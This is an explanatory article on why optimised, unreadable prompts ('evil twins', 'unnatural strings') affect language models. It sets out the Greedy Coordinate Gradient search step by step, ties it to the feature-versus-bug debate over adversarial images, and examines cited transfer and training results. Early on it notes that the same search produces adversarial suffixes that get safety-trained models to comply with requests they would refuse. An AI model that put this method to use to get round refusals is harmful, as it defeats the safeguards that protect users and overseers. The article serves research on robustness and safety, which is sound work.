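# Why unreadable token sequences can carry useful features for language models

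## How unreadable prompts are found, and what "features, not bugs" means

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it to continue. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, but an *optimised prompt* is one that an automatic search found for its effect on a model, whether or not people can read it. Many optimised prompts look like noise. In an example quoted in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), several language models are more likely to give information about star formation after the input "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after the question "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

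The pair comes from *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), by Melamed, McCabe and colleagues. They began with a third prompt, "Describe the star formation process.", collected 100 answers to it from a model, and searched for a string that made those answers probable. The search produced the garbled string, while the plain question is GPT-4's guess at the prompt behind the same answers. They then measured how far the answers to each prompt depart from the answers to the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means no difference. The plain question scored 16.3 and the garbled string 4.4. The original prompt is also plain English and scores zero by definition, so the result doesn't show that gibberish is better than English. The comparison also favoured the garbled string, because the search fitted it directly to the 100 answers, while GPT-4 only guessed. The result still needs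 explaining, because a string that nobody would write as a request brought the model closer to its original behaviour than a fluent paraphrase did.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why an unreadable prompt works. The string may carry content that models in general can use but people cannot perceive. It may work through the ordinary words left in it, such as "of stars". Or it may exploit a flaw in how models handle input unlike their training data. Safety researchers care which explanation is right because the same kind of search also finds adversarial suffixes, unreadable strings that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

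### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama tokeniser's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are split into several. "Bundcules" is not an English word, but its pieces are in the vocabulary, so a search that works token by token can put them side by side.

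At every point in a text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get the probability of a whole passage $t_1,\dots,t_m$ after a prompt $p$, one multiplies these along the passage:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i \mid p,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

If a passage has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its probability is their product, 1/64. This product shrinks quickly as passages get longer, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum.

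Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a per-token average: $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid \dots)\right)$. For the three tokens just mentioned it is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Fluent text has lower perplexity than gibberish.

In the star example, the garbled prompt is very improbable as text, but the answer is quite probable given that prompt. These two probabilities are easy to confuse.

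The search also uses token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model substitutes for tokens before it computes anything else. Unlike a token, which can only be swapped for another, an embedding can be changed slightly, so one can calculate how a small change would affect the result.

### The search, on one sentence

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran their searches on harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles. In one case the open model Pythia-6.9B had continued a passage about a film critic with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The passage had ended with the critic's name, his magazine and the word "wrote", so the continuation was a natural one. The task was then to find ten tokens, any ten, after which the model produces exactly the same sentence. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

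$$L(p_1,\dots,p_{10})=-\log P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid p_1,\dots,p_{10})$$

where the $t$'s are the tokens of the film sentence. The lower the loss, the more probable the target.

Trying every string is hopeless. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens. So the search starts from some string and improves it one swap at a time, and it uses the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each embedding) to estimate which swaps are worth trying. If position $i$ now holds token $x_i$ with embedding $e_{x_i}$, and $v$ is a possible replacement, then

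$$L(\text{after the swap})-L(\text{before})\approx (e_v-e_{x_i})\cdot\nabla_{e_{x_i}}L$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at all ten positions, and scoring every token in the vocabulary then takes little compute. These scores are rough estimates, because the gradient is accurate only for small changes and swapping a token is a large one. So the search uses the gradient only to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, or 2,560 swaps in all. It then picks 256 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting string, and starts the next round from the string with the lowest loss.

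Rakotonirina and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds, or 12,800 trial strings, and kept only the runs that found a prompt producing the target word for word. The prompt they found for the film sentence includes the fragments "Ryan", "SP", "184" and "critics" and ends with a quotation mark. They used ten tokens because the search usually failed with fewer, and adding more was mostly useless.

This is a variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which builds on two well-known earlier methods. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) traces the approach back to HotFlip, a 2018 method that used gradients to pick character swaps that made a text classifier go wrong. In 2020, AutoPrompt applied the idea to "trigger" tokens added to the input of models such as BERT, using a shortlist of candidates instead of a single best guess. These triggers had a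 benign use, improving results on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. GCG followed in 2023 for the kind of model that now powers chat systems, and was used to find adversarial suffixes. Rakotonirina and colleagues note that the benign use has since faded because newer models respond well enough to plain instructions.

### Why the result is unreadable

The loss measures only the probability of the target given the prompt, so a fluent prompt and a garbled one with the same effect get the same score, however improbable the garbled prompt is as text. Because fluent strings are a tiny fraction of all strings, a search that accepts any helpful swap will nearly always end at a garbled one. Changing one token at a time makes this worse, because getting from one good sentence to another usually takes several changes, with ungrammatical strings in between, and nothing in the search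 favors a return to fluent text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang give a reason to doubt that word fragments are what make these prompts unreadable. They trained a small model on children's stories with a tokeniser that never splits a word, then searched for a twin of the sentence "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." The result begins "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete". Apart from a "3" and a closing exclamation mark, it consists of whole English words, but it is still unreadable.

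Anyone who wants readable prompts has to build readability into the search objective. In the evil-twins work, Melamed and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours prompts to which the model assigns high probability. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but in about 70 of 100 cases the prompt found without this term was closer to the original in its effect. In another run, they barred the search from using some 15,000 tokens that do not occur in a corpus of English. This removed many special characters and made no significant difference to how closely the prompts matched the original's effect. So at least some of the strange tokens in such prompts are there only because nothing in the search excluded them, and a token's strangeness is weak evidence that it has any effect.

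### Two meanings of "feature"

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, changed the objective of this kind of search to find strings that look like noise to people but that models can translate back into a given natural sentence. They call these *unnatural strings*. Their title reworks a phrase from research on image classifiers, where "feature" has an exact definition. In research on language models the word often means something else, and mixing up the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

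In the older sense, a feature is a pattern in the input that helps predict the right answer, such as whiskers in a photograph of a cat. Whether a pattern is useful depends on the data, and one can check by counting how often the pattern and the answer occur together.

In the other sense, a feature is something inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A *feature direction* is a direction in that space that represents a concept or behaviour. The further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept influences what the model does next. Melamed, McCabe and Huang instead use "feature" for a single neuron's activation when they train a simple classifier to tell optimised prompts from natural ones.

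The two senses of "feature" can overlap. A classifier that has learned to use whiskers must have a pattern in its activations that tracks whiskers. But a string can also push activations far along some direction without being evidence of anything. An experiment showing that an unreadable prompt moves a model's activations along a known direction therefore shows how the prompt works, but does not show whether it contains a useful feature.

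### The definitions from image classification

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that much of the phenomenon comes from the data. Most researchers had previously treated such examples as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by accidents of the training sample. But training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

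Their definitions are for a task with two classes. Inputs $x$ and labels $y$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A feature $f$ is any function from inputs to real numbers, scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance one. It is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\geq\rho$$

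It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an adversary may make, out of a permitted set $\Delta(x)$. Write $w_f(x,y)$ for the lowest value to which any permitted change can push $y\cdot f(x+\delta)$. The condition is then that this worst case, averaged over the data, stays high enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[w_f(x,y)\right]\geq\gamma$$

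A useful, *non-robust* feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma\geq 0$.

Suppose ear shape, scored $+1$ for cat and $-1$ for dog, is right on 90% of photographs. Its usefulness is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, and no faint change to the pixels alters it. Suppose also that a barely visible texture, scored the same way, is right on 95%, for a usefulness of $0.95-0.05=0.9$. An adversary can give the texture the wrong sign on every image by faintly changing the pixels, which lowers its usefulness to $-1$. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the texture because it is more accurate on ordinary photographs, and this leaves the classifier open to attack. A non-robust feature is thus useful on ordinary photographs but unsafe to rely on when an adversary can change the pixels.

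### Training on labels that look wrong

If non-robust features really carry information about the label, a classifier should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took an image, say of a dog, picked another class as the target, say cat, and altered the image faintly until a standard classifier $C$ took it for a cat:

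$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\leq\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t)$$

where $t$ is the target class, $L_C$ the classifier's loss and $\varepsilon$ the limit on the change. Then they filed the image under "cat". To a person it is a dog with the wrong label. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

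In one version they picked the target class at random for each image. In a harsher version they used a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog image was assigned the class "cat". The visible content in that version is misleading, because a classifier that learned from it would call dogs cats on the test and score close to zero.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet images |
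|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. In the new classifier's training data, every image labeled "cat" showed a dog, and the other classes were mislabeled in the same way. The classifier still put 43.7% of ordinary images in the right class, which it can only have learned to do from the alterations.

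The same idea explains *transfer*, where an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design. Two models trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features for one reverses them for the other. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The better a design learned from it, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled standard models of that design.

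### The replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, along with a response from its authors. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes the initial sceptics as failing to refute the findings and ending up replicating and extending them. That seems fair for the experiment itself, but what it shows about adversarial examples in general was and still is less settled.

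Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The standard method alters an image in whatever direction makes the attacked classifier $f$ favour the target class. On its way from dog to plane it may well make the picture bluer, and blue backgrounds really do go with planes. Nakkiran added a second requirement, that ten other classifiers $f_i$ trained on the same task should go on giving the correct label:

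$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right]$$

The attack now penalizes an alteration for anything the other classifiers would also respond to. It still succeeded on its own target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the standard method. On freshly trained classifiers, it had the intended effect 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. When he repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with these images, the new classifier got 2.5% of normal test images right, compared with 23.7% using the standard method. The 2.5% is below chance because the classifier had nothing else to learn from and so learned the visible content under the wrong labels. It scored 75.9% when he marked it against the shifted labels.

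He also gave a toy example in which each image is all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfectly robust classifier exists for this task. When a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a tiny change to almost any image flipped its prediction, but stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The data contained no fragile pattern, so the brittleness came from overfitting.

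Nakkiran concluded that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted most of this. They wrote that they had never claimed adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing every bug would leave the examples that rest on useful patterns. They also argued that his result fits their explanation, because if transfer comes from shared features, a new model should learn nothing from examples that do not transfer. Nakkiran's figures support this, since the images that almost never fooled a fresh classifier also taught a new one almost nothing about normal images.

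Researchers still disagree about how much the standard method relies on such features. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their fixed-rule classifiers learned the invisible association better than the visible one, which a small leak of useful patterns would not produce. In Nakkiran's replication, the new classifier also favoured the invisible association with one way of limiting the alteration (33.2% against 27.3%), but favoured the visible one with another (40.4% against 23.7%).

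Other objections concern the definition. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because, for every robust feature, one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on inputs that never occur. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features. Gabriel Goh showed that adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one produces a sum that counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition includes such mixtures, but say the experiment rules them out. Under the fixed rule, the robust part of the mixture would point to the wrong class, so the new classifier would fail.

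Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what the new classifier learns from. He trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to the normal test set. Wrong labels can carry information if they are another model's mistakes. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second model can learn from that horse that green goes with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since the second model could not do well on real images unless the first model had learned good patterns.

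Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature must do more than correlate with a label. They point out that a meaningless mark stamped on every cat photograph in a training set would also predict "cat", but nobody would call it a real property of cats. The researchers made images containing only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier (one trained on labelled images), and used them to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each, they measured how well a simple classifier on top of the network did, relative to one on a network trained on natural images, and took the worst of the four results as the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored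 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. With supervised training alone, the two were nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823.

Taking the worst of four is a severe standard. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features would meet it, and the features remain useful under their definition. Li and colleagues do show a limit on what transfer can prove, because adversarial examples transferred easily between different network designs with the same kind of training, but poorly between kinds of training even when the design was the same. A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), looks for the cause in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

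### What would count as a feature in text

The argument changes in two ways when applied to language. First, people can see every token of an unreadable prompt but cannot make sense of it, so the prompt is not a faint alteration of something else. The counterpart of a small change to the pixels is therefore a swap of one or two tokens. Second, there is no class label, so "the right answer" has to mean something like the correct reply to a question about the sentence that the string stands for.

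The same tests apply with those substitutions. If a string found on one model also worked on models and tasks not used in the search, that would be evidence for a feature. Stronger evidence would be that a fresh model trained on unreadable strings paired with correct answers did better on ordinary text than a model trained on random tokens with the same answers. The evidence would point to a bug if the string worked only on the model it was found on, or if training on such strings taught a new model no more than training on random tokens. Duan and colleagues base their case on transfer and on this kind of training.

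Neither test rules out the possibility that the legible words cause the effect. "Of stars" would transfer to any model trained on English, and a prompt made of one telling word and nine tokens of noise is the kind of mixture that Goh described. In the image experiment, the fixed rule addressed this problem by making the visible content point to the wrong answer. An equally strict text experiment would need strings whose readable words suggest one reply while the whole string produces another. A weaker test would compare an optimised prompt with the same words shuffled among random symbols and measure how much of the effect remains.

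The search method also affects what kind of string is found. Nakkiran got pure bugs by penalising whatever other classifiers responded to, whereas Duan and colleagues scored each candidate string on more than one model, which selects for content that models share. If their strings transfer, that shows such strings exist, but not that a search on a single model with a single target finds the same kind. Even wide transfer would not rule out shortcuts, because nearly all language models learn by predicting the next token, and Li and colleagues found that shortcuts also transfer between models with the same kind of training.

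## The evidence that unreadable prompts carry usable content

Most of the evidence for the first explanation, that unreadable strings carry content which models in general can use, comes from two groups. Melamed and colleagues searched for strings that had the same effect on one model as a given prompt, and found that most of them also worked on other models. Duan and colleagues asked models questions about the sentences their unnatural strings corresponded to, and also trained models on the strings.

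### Evil twins on other models

Two prompts have the same effect if every possible answer is equally probable after both. Melamed and colleagues measure the gap between an original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ as

$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\right]$$

where $d$ is an answer that the model generates after the original prompt. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so they sample $n$ of them and take the average:

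$$\hat d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\log P(d_i\mid p)\right]$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, so it does not affect the search. The rest is the loss from the film example, summed over 100 sampled answers instead of one target sentence.

The garbled star-formation prompt scored 4.4, which means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about $e^{4.4}\approx 80$ times less probable after the garbled one. For a 100-token answer, that is about 4% less probable per token. GPT-4's plain question scored 16.3, or about 15% less per token for an answer of the same length. A low score doesn't guarantee a sensible reply every time, so one has to look at the replies as well. For example, a prompt that behaved exactly like the original half the time and produced rubbish the other half would score only $\log 2$, about 0.7.

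The searches ran on the open model Vicuna-7B and covered 100 prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chat models. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens came closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's guess about 54% of the time, while those that started from GPT-4's guess improved on guesses of that kind 92% of the time.

Searches with arbitrary starts give stronger evidence, because any relevant word in the result must come from the search. For "When were atomic weapons first used?" the result begins with "Cuando", Spanish for "when", contains "nuclear", and ends with the stem of the Russian verb "to use". The search used 100 answers to the question but not the question itself, and it still recovered parts of the question's meaning. The string is unreadable partly because most readers of English don't know Russian.

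To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues took the 100 strings that had started from GPT-4's guesses and gave them unchanged to 14 models. GPT-4 then rated each reply from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, got the top rating on 71 of the strings. Gemini Pro got it on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 54. Claude 3 Haiku got it on only 36, while every other model got it on more than 50.

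These figures are high for strings that the researchers fitted to a single 7-billion-parameter model, using a search that didn't select for transfer to other models. But the strings began as fluent English, and some are still mostly English. Any competent model would answer the twin "priewererve difference between active and regular listeningUP", for example, and the ratings don't separate such cases from strings with little English left.

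A second transfer test avoids this problem because all its searches started from arbitrary tokens. It used Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size and were trained on the same data in the same order. Melamed and colleagues report that strings from larger models transfer very well to smaller ones, while strings from smaller models transfer less well to larger ones. Much of this asymmetry comes from how they measured transfer. They divided a string's score on the new model by its score on the model it came from, and larger models give higher scores regardless of which model the string came from.

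It is fairer to compare the transferred strings with strings found by searching on the new model itself. On the 70-million-parameter model, strings from the 6.9-billion-parameter model had an average score of 17.96, which is 35% worse than the 13.29 for strings found on the smaller model. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, strings from the smaller model averaged 28.45, which is 44% worse than the 19.72 for strings found on the larger one. The strings therefore lose some of their effect when transferred in either direction, even though the two models have identical training data.

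Melamed and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of each prompt and found that the importance of order varied by model. With the Pythia models, shuffling disturbed the natural prompt more than its twin in nearly every pair, so those twins work rather like a bag of words, in which order hardly matters. With Mistral-7B, the twin was more sensitive to shuffling in about three quarters of pairs, and with Vicuna there was no clear difference.

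### Searching for a sentence instead of its effect

A twin only has to reproduce the answers to a prompt. The strings of Duan and colleagues have to let a model write out the sentence $S$ itself. The search looks for the string with the highest score

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{t}\sum_{M}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

where $x$ is a candidate string, $M$ runs over the models in the search and $t$ over instructions such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The two models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. A string that works only because of an oddity in one of them will score badly on the other, and lose to a string that both can translate.

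The Mistral and Vicuna tokenisers split text differently, so a one-token swap for Mistral may be several tokens for Vicuna. In each round, the search therefore uses each model's gradients to propose single-token swaps for that model. It then converts all the candidate prompts back into plain text, scores each one on both models and keeps the best.

The search starts with all the words of $S$ in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them, and then replaces tokens.

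As a check, Duan and colleagues asked for translations of the finished strings. For short invented facts, 56% of the translations matched the original word for word, and a separate model judged that 86% kept the meaning. For the contexts of arithmetic problems, the figures were 66% and 65%. So about a third of the arithmetic strings failed at the task the search had optimised them for.

A string could pass this check even if it were only a list of words. For example, one of the sentences was "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500." A model can guess it from "Ruiz", "receives", "monthly", "salary" and "$500" in any order, because few other sentences would use those words. Testing whether the search adds anything requires comparing its strings with the same words in shuffled order.

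### Questions about unreadable contexts

Duan and colleagues made that comparison on two test sets. In both, the model gets a context in one of three forms (natural, shuffled with noise, or unnatural) and a question about it in plain English. The shuffled form is the kind of text the search starts from.

The first set, SynContextQA, has 100 contexts about companies and people that do not exist, so a model can't answer from memory. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 candidates, and the researchers used clustering to choose 100 that differ from one another. A typical context is "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". One question asks what EcoGardens launched, and another asks which company launched the initiative. A reply counts as correct if it contains the right keywords. The second set, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems.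 Each answer is a number that does not appear in the context, so the model can't just copy it.

The table gives accuracy for the five models that had no part in the search.

| Model | SynContextQA: shuffled with noise | Unnatural | Natural | SimGSM8K: shuffled with noise | Unnatural | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
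| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

This is the best single piece of evidence for usable content. The shuffled contexts contain all the original words, so the presence of those words alone can't account for the difference between 0.27 and 0.54. Something the search changed made the strings more useful, even to models whose gradients the search never used. The gains on the arithmetic set range from 20 to 37 points, whereas with 100 problems, chance alone moves a score near one half by about five points.

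Duan and colleagues report that the strings recover 82% of the natural accuracy on SynContextQA and about 61% on SimGSM8K. Those figures slightly overstate the strings' effect, because shuffled words already recover 55% and 30%. The search recovers about 59% of the accuracy lost to shuffling on SynContextQA and 44% on SimGSM8K.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with content. In a second version of the test, the researchers gave the context in one dialogue turn, had the model reply "OK, got it", and asked the question in the next turn. On the same shuffled contexts from SynContextQA, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.29 to 0.51. The text was identical, so the earlier failures can't all have been due to missing information. Perhaps the model more often treated the jumble as a mistake in the first format. The searched strings still have an advantage in the dialogue format. On the first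 set it is still 26 points on average (0.86 against 0.60), while on the second it shrinks from 27 points to 18 (0.51 against 0.33).

The ability doesn't depend on chat training either. Duan and colleagues tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, and gave them eight worked examples in plain English to show the format. Mistral-7B scored 0.38 on the unnatural arithmetic contexts and 0.71 on the natural ones, while Llama-3-8B scored 0.42 and 0.87. So models can learn to read unnatural contexts from ordinary text alone, without training to handle users' messy instructions.

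### The starfish example

One arithmetic context reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Duan and colleagues print its unnatural version beside a baseline in which they kept only the 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model. The table shows what happens to each original word in both versions.

| Original word | Unnatural string | Baseline with 70% of tokens |
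|---|---|---|
| Carly | present, inside a piece of code | present |
| collected | present, after "seastar" | present |
| 7 | present, after "absolutely" | present |
| starfish | present, after "14" | present |
| with (twice) | present once | missing |
| 5 | present, between exclamation marks | present |
| arms (twice) | present once | present twice |
| each | present, as the first word | present |
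| and | present, as the second word | present |
| one | present, with a second "One" later | present |
| seastar | present, before "collected" | present |
| 14 | present, before "starfish" | missing |

All twelve distinct words remain in the unnatural string, including every number. The string also contains words like "dinner", "shortly" and "constructed", bits of program code, and a fragment that looks German. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the Singapore department of one of the researchers, describes such text as having "no recognizable words". That description is wrong for this string, which the article prints.

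The string doesn't show how the numbers are grouped. Suppose the question is how many arms the animals have in total. The right calculation is $7\times5+14=49$, but the same numbers also allow $7\times14+5=103$ and $5\times14+7=77$. The order of the string doesn't help and may even mislead, since "14" comes directly before "starfish". A model could rule out 103 by using the fact that starfish usually have five arms, but it would still have to choose between the other two. This is therefore harder than looking up a keyword, though a model that guessed well would often be right.

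The baseline reads almost like English, but it omits the 14, which is needed to work out the total. Duan and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B scored 0.24 with baselines of this kind and 0.75 with unnatural strings. They take the gap as a sign that their strings preserve a structure that models need for reasoning. For the starfish problem, at least, the comparison is uneven because only the unnatural string contains all the numbers.

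Another of their results supports this. When they added random tokens to the shortened texts, Llama-3-70B scored 0.28 instead of 0.24, and the other models' scores also changed little. Since the random tokens did almost no harm, the low scores must come mainly from what the researchers had removed. A fair version of this baseline would keep every number and drop only other words. The case for usable content should rest on the shuffled contexts, which are the better control because they remove nothing.

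Even there, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from word order alone, because the search can choose among many arrangements while the control is a single random one. The string the search found for "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." contains the company's name twice and has the German word "durch" (roughly "by") next to "20%". The verb "increased" is missing, but a question about how much the price increased would supply it. Repetition, translation and a lucky arrangement can all make a jumble easier to use, and a patient reader can see all three. A search that could only rearrange the original words would isolate the effect of order.

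### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from unnatural instructions. They used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions with good answers, which researchers use to train base models to follow instructions. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, because the search can't handle long ones, and then found an unnatural version of each. They left the answers in ordinary English. They trained three base models on these pairs and compared them with the same models trained on the shortened natural instructions.

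The comparison used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o picks the better of two replies and a correction removes its preference for long ones. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. Unnatural training won against natural training 49.78% of the time with Llama-3-8B, 47.13% with Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% with Llama-3-70B. Duan and colleagues report an average of 49.71% in the abstract, which matches these figures, but 48.82% in a passage in the body.

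So training on gibberish instructions is about as good as training on clear ones. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because training with no instructions at all also works fairly well. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) had trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers alone, leaving each instruction blank. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained normally, while the base model, without this training, won 2.4%. With OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pre-training, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

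Such training probably works because Llama-2-7B already links instructions to answers and mainly has to learn what an answer looks like. Before any such training, the model gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction training. Even narrow training helped somewhat. Llama-2-7B trained only to write poems from titles won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions.

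An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with newer models and three sets of answers. Gemma-2-9B, trained on answers alone, won 40% of comparisons against the normally trained version, and human raters found 90% of its replies acceptable. It did worse on detailed requests, meeting 74% of the separate requirements in one test, against 79% with normal training.

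Training on natural answers teaches a model tone, format and when to stop, whatever text replaces the instruction. A win rate near 50% in Duan and colleagues' results therefore has to be compared with a baseline of perhaps 40% or more, and only the difference can be credited to the unreadable strings.

Duan and colleagues included the empty baseline and another that replaces each instruction with random tokens. They report that both did much worse on AlpacaEval. The following scores are from MixEval, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

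| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unnatural | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

With Gemma-2-9B, unnatural instructions did as well as natural ones, but empty instructions scored only 0.023 lower. The instructions contributed so little that matching natural training is weak evidence that unnatural ones carry usable content. Scores on individual parts of the benchmark are also noisy, so Gemma's higher mathematics score after training with random tokens (0.668, against 0.490 with natural instructions) is not a reason to prefer random tokens. For Llama-3-8B, empty instructions beat natural ones on the multiple-choice questions (0.579 against 0.545), and real instructions had an advantage only where the model had to write its own answer.

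Llama-3-70B, by contrast, did benefit from the instructions. It scored 0.631 with empty instructions, 0.748 with unnatural ones and 0.760 with natural ones, so the unnatural instructions produced about nine tenths of the gain from natural ones. It also did best of the models on the unnatural arithmetic contexts. A plausible explanation is that it could work out what most of the unnatural strings were asking, so the pairs still showed it answers that fit their instructions. With random tokens, the answers don't fit the instructions, and a model may learn to pay less attention to what it is asked.

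This training test is less strict than the image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new classifier was trained from scratch on altered pictures. Llama-3-70B had already been trained on language, so the result shows that a trained model can use unnatural strings, but not whether a model could learn anything about language from them alone. The test also has no shuffled-word baseline, so a jumbled list of each instruction's keywords might have worked just as well.

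Duan and colleagues also tested whether the strings have regularities of their own. They made unnatural versions of 1,333 GSM8K training problems and 654 test problems. They paired each training problem with several correct solutions, for 14,886 examples, and trained four models on them. These models averaged 31.8% accuracy on the unnatural test problems. The average was 20.6% when the training problems were in their natural versions, 14.5% when they were empty, and 11.9% when they were random tokens. All four models did best after training on the unnatural versions.

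Since the models had to answer unreadable questions they had never seen, they must have learned something general about how to read such strings. Duan and colleagues conclude that the strings contain unnatural patterns that carry over from one string to another. But a model could instead have learned to skip code fragments and collect the numbers, which would work even if the noise had no pattern. Performance was also low in absolute terms, and the researchers acknowledge that training on unnatural problems generally did not match training on natural ones. They suspect that the problems are too long for the search to find good unnatural versions.

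### How the models make sense of the strings

Duan and colleagues propose that models first pick out the relevant words and then work out how they belong together.

For the first step, they removed one token at a time and measured how far this moved the model's internal state:

$$I(x_i)=\left\lVert h(x_{1:n})-h(x_{1:n}\setminus x_i)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is the last layer's activations at the final position, which the model uses to predict the next token. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tokens from the original sentence mostly ranked high and the others mostly ranked low. This fits the idea that the prompts are words mixed with noise, though the two groups overlap. The method can't detect noise tokens that matter only in combination, because it removes tokens one at a time.

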